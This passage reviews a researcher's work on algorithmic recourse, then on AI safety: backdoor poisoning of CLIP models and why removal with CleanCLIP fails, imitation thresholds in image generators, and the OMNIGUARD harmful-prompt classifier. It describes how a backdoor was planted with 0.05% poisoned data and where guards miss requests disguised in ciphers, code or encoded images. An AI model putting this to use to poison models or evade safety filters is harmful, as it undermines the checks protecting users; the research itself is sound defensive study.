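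FastAR still did poorly on variety. On German credit, its diversity score was 0.7%, compared with 37% for L2C, and it took 10,605 seconds for the whole test set, compared with 18 for L2C. Much of that time came from running 100 versions. With 100 answers for each of 200 people, FastAR took about half a second per answer. That is slower than the 0.07 seconds Verma and colleagues reported, but the two teams used different set-ups. The comparison with L2C shows that FastAR is a bad choice for producing many alternatives, which it was not built to do.

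On a dataset of applications to master's programmes, only 85% of FastAR's answers satisfied the rule against losing research experience. FastAR can't take a step that its transition function forbids, so Vo and colleagues may not have built that rule into the function. If so, the guarantee depends on someone entering every rule correctly.

### Recommender systems and industry

Verma and his co-authors later applied similar ideas to recommender systems. RecXplainer, from 2022, explains a recommendation through the user's preferences for attributes of the item, such as a film's genre, whereas the more familiar kind of explanation refers only to something similar the user watched. RecRec, from 2023, provides recourse for creators by identifying which features of an item to change so that the system ranks it higher for a given set of users.

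Recourse is less reliable in a ranking than in lending. A lender can approve every applicant who reaches the threshold, but only one item can be first on a user's list, so if many creators follow the same advice, some of them will gain nothing.

Two short papers from 2021 discuss why explanation methods are hard to use in business. In "Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning: Challenges Revisited", Verma, Dickerson and Hines drew on their experience at Arthur AI to suggest why businesses had been slow to use counterfactual explanations. "Pitfalls of Explainable ML: An Industry Perspective" covers explanation methods more broadly and lists practical problems that researchers had neglected. Both are position papers, so they are better evidence of what practitioners at one company found difficult than of how common each problem is.

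### If the model or the applicant changes

Recourse advice may no longer work by the time an applicant has followed it, because the lender may have changed its model. The 2020 review noted that all the methods it covered assume an unchanging model, while banks and credit card companies may update theirs every 12 to 18 months. An applicant who followed the cleaner's plan could face at least two updates before finishing the degree. Step-by-step advice is more realistic than a single jump, but the longer a plan takes, the more likely the model is to change before the applicant completes it.

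Seeking the smallest possible change makes the problem worse. Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi (2025), in *From Search to Sampling*, explain that methods that do this often place people right at the model's decision boundary, where a slight shift can reverse the result. In the invented lending rule, the applicant who waits two years scores exactly 60. If the lender raises the threshold to 62 in the meantime, the applicant is still rejected. FastAR has a similar weakness because it stops at the first profile the model approves. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, also describe severe robustness problems in leading methods.

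One response is to recommend a larger change than the current model requires. A method called ROAR looks for recourse that would survive the worst change to the model within a set limit, while PROBE allows for people who don't follow the advice exactly. This requires more effort from the applicant, who in the lending example would have to wait three years to reach 64. Garg and colleagues object that neither method accounts for whether the resulting profile is realistic. Their own method, GenRe, learns from real people whom the model approves with enough confidence, giving more weight to those who resemble the applicant. This should keep its advice realistic, and a strict confidence requirement would add some margin, though it can't guarantee approval by a future model.

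Lenders could also retrain the recourse system after each update. For FastAR, this takes at most two hours on these datasets, and the new policy can start from the applicant's current situation. But retraining doesn't make up for the years an applicant may have spent following advice that no longer works. A lender could avoid this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, at the risk of making some loans it would refuse under its newer model.

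Advice can fail even if the model stays fixed, because the applicant's other circumstances may change. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, classify explanations by what they guarantee for a given classifier. They show that nearly all existing methods produce a weak type, which guarantees a different decision only if the person's other features stay the same. A stronger type works however those features change. In the lending example, advice to earn $52,000 is weak because it fails if the applicant changes jobs, while advice to earn $60,000 is strong because that income is enough even with no time in the job.

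Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can always provide the strong type when the explanation consists only of new feature values. For some applicants, the lender can therefore give only conditional advice and should state the conditions.

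## Robustness and safety of large models

Verma's recourse papers took a model as given and looked for changes that would lead it to produce the desired decision. In his later work, he studies whether large models are trustworthy. He writes on his website that he wants to understand how a model's decisions depend on its training data, and to use this to make models more robust. He is now interested in AI safety and security, which he expects to be the "biggest beneficiary" of robustness research.

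In his thesis, Verma asks how people who want to stay in control can trust large models to decide correctly. Models have become more capable, but they have also grown larger, and they are more opaque because neural networks represent information in ways people can't read. He sets out to answer the question by making models more interpretable, examining their robustness and ensuring that society can safely rely on them.

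### Backdoors that survive cleaning

His 2021 work with Ernst and Just looked for training records that make a model unfair by accident. An attacker can also deliberately plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input later sets off. Models that learn from millions of web images and captions are vulnerable because nobody can check all the data by hand. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether developers can remove a backdoor after training. A revised version appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in 2025.

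They worked with CLIP, a type of model that has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents an input internally. Training brings each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. For image j, training tries to reduce

−log [ exp(s_jj / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_jk / τ) ]

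where s_jk is the similarity between image j and caption k, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. A matching term does the same for each caption. Together they make up the simple contrastive objective. A stronger objective adds self-supervised learning, which also matches each image, and each caption, with an altered copy of itself. Models trained this way are usually more accurate.

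Verma and colleagues planted a harmless backdoor that made a model label any picture containing a small patch as a banana. They needed to alter only 0.05% of the training data, or 3,000 of 6 million image-caption pairs. The trigger worked on more than 99% of test pictures, whichever training objective they used.

They tried to remove it with CleanCLIP, then the leading method for models that have already been trained. CleanCLIP trains the model further on a small, trustworthy dataset, using both the contrastive and self-supervised terms, to break the link between trigger and label. They used 100,000 clean pairs and up to 14 learning rates, and counted a model as clean if the trigger worked on at most 5% of pictures. The table gives the accuracy of the best clean model in each case on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph.

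| Training data | Objective | Accuracy before cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | Contrastive only | 16.00% | 16.49% | +3% |
| 3 million pairs | Contrastive and self-supervised | 17.04% | 14.16% | −17% |
| 6 million pairs | Contrastive only | 23.76% | 24.04% | +1% |
| 6 million pairs | Contrastive and self-supervised | 23.86% | 13.05% | −45% |

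The simple objective also did better in other settings, but cleaning now reduced accuracy. When the researchers planted the backdoor by further training an existing CLIP model, the model lost 17% of its accuracy after cleaning with the simple objective and 33% with the stronger one. With a different kind of image network, the losses were 30% and 41%. The existing CLIP model is probably the most realistic case, because its accuracy was about 60% and many developers start from a ready-made model.

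A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure how often it still works, and must therefore guess when to stop cleaning. This hardly mattered with the simple objective, because the runs settled at high accuracy and a low trigger success rate. With the stronger objective, the best model appeared partway through a run, and further training could both lower accuracy and revive the backdoor.

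CleanCLIP also depends heavily on clean data. Verma and colleagues repeated the cleaning with five contaminated pairs among the 100,000. Models trained with the simple objective kept their accuracy, but the trigger still worked 30–50% of the time. With the stronger objective, the model trained on 6 million pairs counted as clean only after losing about 80% of its accuracy, and the trigger's success rate on the model trained on the smaller dataset never fell below 90%.

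The reason the stronger objective makes cleaning harder is not settled. Cleaning might fail because it repeats the objectives of the original training. To test this, the researchers added a third cleaning objective, based on sorting images into groups, but it didn't help. They concluded that the stronger objective implants the backdoor more firmly. That is plausible, but the cleaning still used both original objectives, so the test doesn't rule out the first explanation. The two kinds of model also differed in batch size, the number of pairs processed at once, which was 256 for the simple objective and 128 for the stronger one. Adding noise to the model's weights, doubling the clean data and cleaning for five times as long also failed.

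Verma and colleagues advise developers who use web data to train with the simple contrastive objective and accept slightly lower accuracy. This is sensible for anyone who plans to use CleanCLIP and has data they can trust. They give the same advice when the data used for cleaning contains a few contaminated examples, but the evidence for this is weaker because the trigger works 30–50% of the time, far above their own limit of 5%. Researchers have since published clean-up methods that outperform CleanCLIP, so a developer choosing an objective now would need to repeat the comparison with those methods.

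### How many images it takes to imitate a subject

An image generator trained on web pictures may also learn, without anyone intending it, to produce a real person's face or a living artist's style. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, asked how many training images of a subject this requires, a number they call the imitation threshold. Imitation here means generating new pictures in which people can recognise the subject, rather than reproducing a particular training image, which is memorisation.

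The direct way to find the threshold is to train many copies of an image generator, each with a different number of images of the same person. Verma and his co-authors estimated that this would cost $10 million for a single subject with 100,000 images. Their cheaper method, MIMETIC², compares different subjects within one existing model.

They assembled four sets of 400 subjects each: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles. For each subject, they searched the training captions for the name, then used image recognition to discard pictures that didn't show the subject, because on average only 60% of the pictures whose captions named a subject contained it. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each subject with Stable Diffusion, whose training data is public. The imitation score is the average similarity between the embeddings of these pictures and those of the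 subject's training images.

Finally, they sorted the subjects by number of training images and used a standard algorithm to find the first point where the average score jumps. In an invented example, subjects with 50, 150 and 300 images score 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, while those with 400 and 900 images score 0.30 and 0.35, so the threshold is about 400 images.

| Stable Diffusion version | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art | Modern art |
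|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarise these thresholds as 200 to 600 images and conclude that the models can't imitate a subject with fewer than 200, but their figures for classical art contradict this conclusion. The journal version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), covers four models and three training datasets and gives a range of 200 to 700 images.

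The method relies on three assumptions. The first is that subjects within a set are interchangeable, so the model would imitate any two politicians with 300 images each equally well. The second is that nothing else influences both the number of images and the imitation score. The third is that every image of a subject contributes equally to what the model learns about that subject.

Verma and colleagues tested interchangeability and found that it held, but they acknowledge that images are not equally useful. One celebrity appears alone in only six of her 706 images in the data, and the model imitates her poorly. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians have about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may be why the threshold for politicians is lower.

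Different spellings of a name also cause errors. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception to the threshold because the model imitated her well, although the data contained only 172 images under that name. It contained another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie Newton".

To check the scores against human judgement, they asked 15 people to rate generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half above the threshold and half below. The ratings correlated with the imitation scores at 0.85. In 82.5% of cases, the threshold agreed with people's judgement of whether the model had imitated the celebrity. For art, only one expert rated the pictures, covering 20 styles and agreeing with the threshold on 95% of them. These checks support the scores more than the exact thresholds, because moving a threshold changes the classification only of subjects close to it.

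They also argue that the thresholds are accurate because those for the two sets of faces, and for the two sets of art styles, differ by a tiny fraction of the training dataset. But any such difference looks tiny next to a dataset of billions of images. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the threshold is 56% higher for celebrities than for politicians, and 77% higher for modern art than for classical art.

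Verma and colleagues suggest two uses for the threshold. It could serve as evidence in disputes, because a claim that a model imitates someone is less likely to be true if the training data contains few images of that person. Developers could also keep the number of images of each person below it. For privacy, the researchers would rather set the threshold too low than too high, because the greater harm is a model that can imitate someone it was meant to protect. A developer who used the threshold as a limit would still have to find every spelling of every name. The limit also wouldn't stop a user from training the finished model further on a few pictures of someone, a case the study doesn't cover.

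The threshold is less useful in copyright cases, because copyright generally protects individual works, not an artist's style. A model may reproduce a picture that appears many times in its training data, even if the data includes few other works by the artist. A low image count therefore makes imitation of a style less likely but doesn't rule out copying.

### OMNIGUARD

OMNIGUARD deals with what users ask of a model after training, unlike the backdoor and imitation studies, which concern what a model learns during training. Many developers use a guard model, a separate model that checks whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. Guard models tend to work well in English but less well in languages with little training data, or on requests made through images or recordings. The main model may understand such requests even though its safety training never covered those languages or formats.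 A guard model also adds delay and cost, since it is often a large language model itself.

Verma and colleagues wanted to use the embeddings that the main model already computes instead of a separate guard. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which produces new embeddings. At some layers, a sentence and its translation have similar embeddings, so a classifier that learns to recognise harm from those embeddings in one language can also recognise it in others.

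To find the best layer, they defined a Universality Score, or U-Score. If e_i is the embedding of an English sentence and l_i that of its translation, the score for N sentences is

U = (1/N) Σ_i cos(e_i, l_i) − [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} cos(e_i, l_j)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The U-Score is the average similarity of translation pairs minus that of unrelated pairs.

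Suppose the English sentences "The dog is asleep" and "The bank is closed" each have a French translation. At an early layer, the translation pairs have similarities of 0.95 and 0.93, and the mismatched pairs have 0.88 and 0.84, so the U-Score is 0.94 − 0.86 = 0.08. At a middle layer, the translation pairs have 0.74 and 0.70, and the mismatched pairs have 0.20 and 0.16, so the U-Score is 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54. The middle layer is better even though its translation pairs are less similar, because the early layer gives almost everything a similar embedding.

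In Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, the U-Score was highest at layer 57 of 81. Verma and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the words and word fragments in a prompt at that layer and fed the result to a small neural network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. Only this classifier needs training. They started from 2,800 English examples and used translations into half of the study's 73 languages. Average accuracy on four toxicity tests was 73% with layer 57, 68% with layer 75 and 59% with the last layer.

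### How accurate and fast it is

OMNIGUARD averaged 86.22% accuracy across 53 natural languages and 73.06% across 20 cipher languages, which are simple encodings of English text. Its accuracy was 81.88% on languages absent from its training, compared with 75.13% for PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model that had been given extra training on the same languages as OMNIGUARD.

Verma and colleagues report that OMNIGUARD beats the strongest rival by 11.57% in the multilingual setting, but by their own averages its lead is about five points. Across 13 benchmarks, OMNIGUARD averages 85.55% and the stricter version of AegisGuard, another guard model, averages 80.44%. The 11.57 figure is the gap, allowing for rounding, between OMNIGUARD and PolyGuard, which averages 73.97%. Six of the benchmarks are multilingual, and the other seven are English benchmarks that the team translated into the other languages,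 including the cipher languages. On the six multilingual benchmarks alone, OMNIGUARD leads PolyGuard by only 86.36% to 83.19%.

OMNIGUARD is good at catching harmful requests across languages, but its average scores are weak evidence of how often it would block harmless ones. Another guard in the comparison, which flags almost nothing as harmful, scored below 1% on nine of the 13 benchmarks and between 39% and 50% on the other four. The nine must therefore consist almost entirely of harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would get nearly full marks on them. On the four that also contain harmless prompts, PolyGuard was ahead of OMNIGUARD by about 1.5 to 3 points.

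OMNIGUARD's speed advantage is much larger. It took 0.04 seconds on average to check a benchmark of harmful prompts, compared with 4.85 seconds for DuoGuard, the next fastest, and 410 seconds for PolyGuard. That makes OMNIGUARD about 120 times as fast as DuoGuard, which was also far less accurate. The 0.04 seconds covers only the small classifier, since the main model has to process the prompt anyway. As a stand-alone filter, OMNIGUARD would lose this advantage because it would have to run a 70-billion-parameter model to get the embeddings.

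The same approach works for images and audio if image-caption pairs or recordings and transcripts replace the translations. OMNIGUARD's average accuracy was 88.31% for images and 93.09% for audio. Verma and colleagues knew of no existing guard for audio. The reported 20.44% gain for images is again an average over two groups of tests, and most of it came from pictures of disguised text. On images accompanied by a question, OMNIGUARD scored 95.44%, compared with 88.74% for the best rival.

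### Where it falls short

OMNIGUARD's performance is limited by how well the main model understands the input. On pictures of text in one of the encodings, it detected just 0.4% of harmful requests. Across languages, its accuracy tended to be lower where Llama was worse at telling positive sentences from negative ones. A model that can't understand a harmful request is also less able to carry it out, which makes this limitation less worrying. OMNIGUARD is also weak against unfamiliar kinds of disguise. When harmful requests were written as computer code, its accuracy started near 50%, though fewer than five examples raised it close to 100%.

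OMNIGUARD also requires access to the main model's embeddings, so Verma and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for closed-source models. This limitation applies to outsiders, but a company that runs a closed model has its embeddings and could build such a classifier itself.

The other models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how OMNIGUARD ranks among newer guard models. In December 2025, Zhu, Wen and colleagues introduced a different system with the same name in *OMNIGUARD: Unified Omni-Modal Guardrails with Deliberate Reasoning*. They trained separate guard models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on more than 210,000 examples. These models also handle video, name the rule a request breaks and explain the judgement in writing. Verma's classifier gives only a verdict, but adds almost no delay. A service that has to justify its refusals might accept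 the slower models, perhaps only for prompts that a fast classifier has already flagged.
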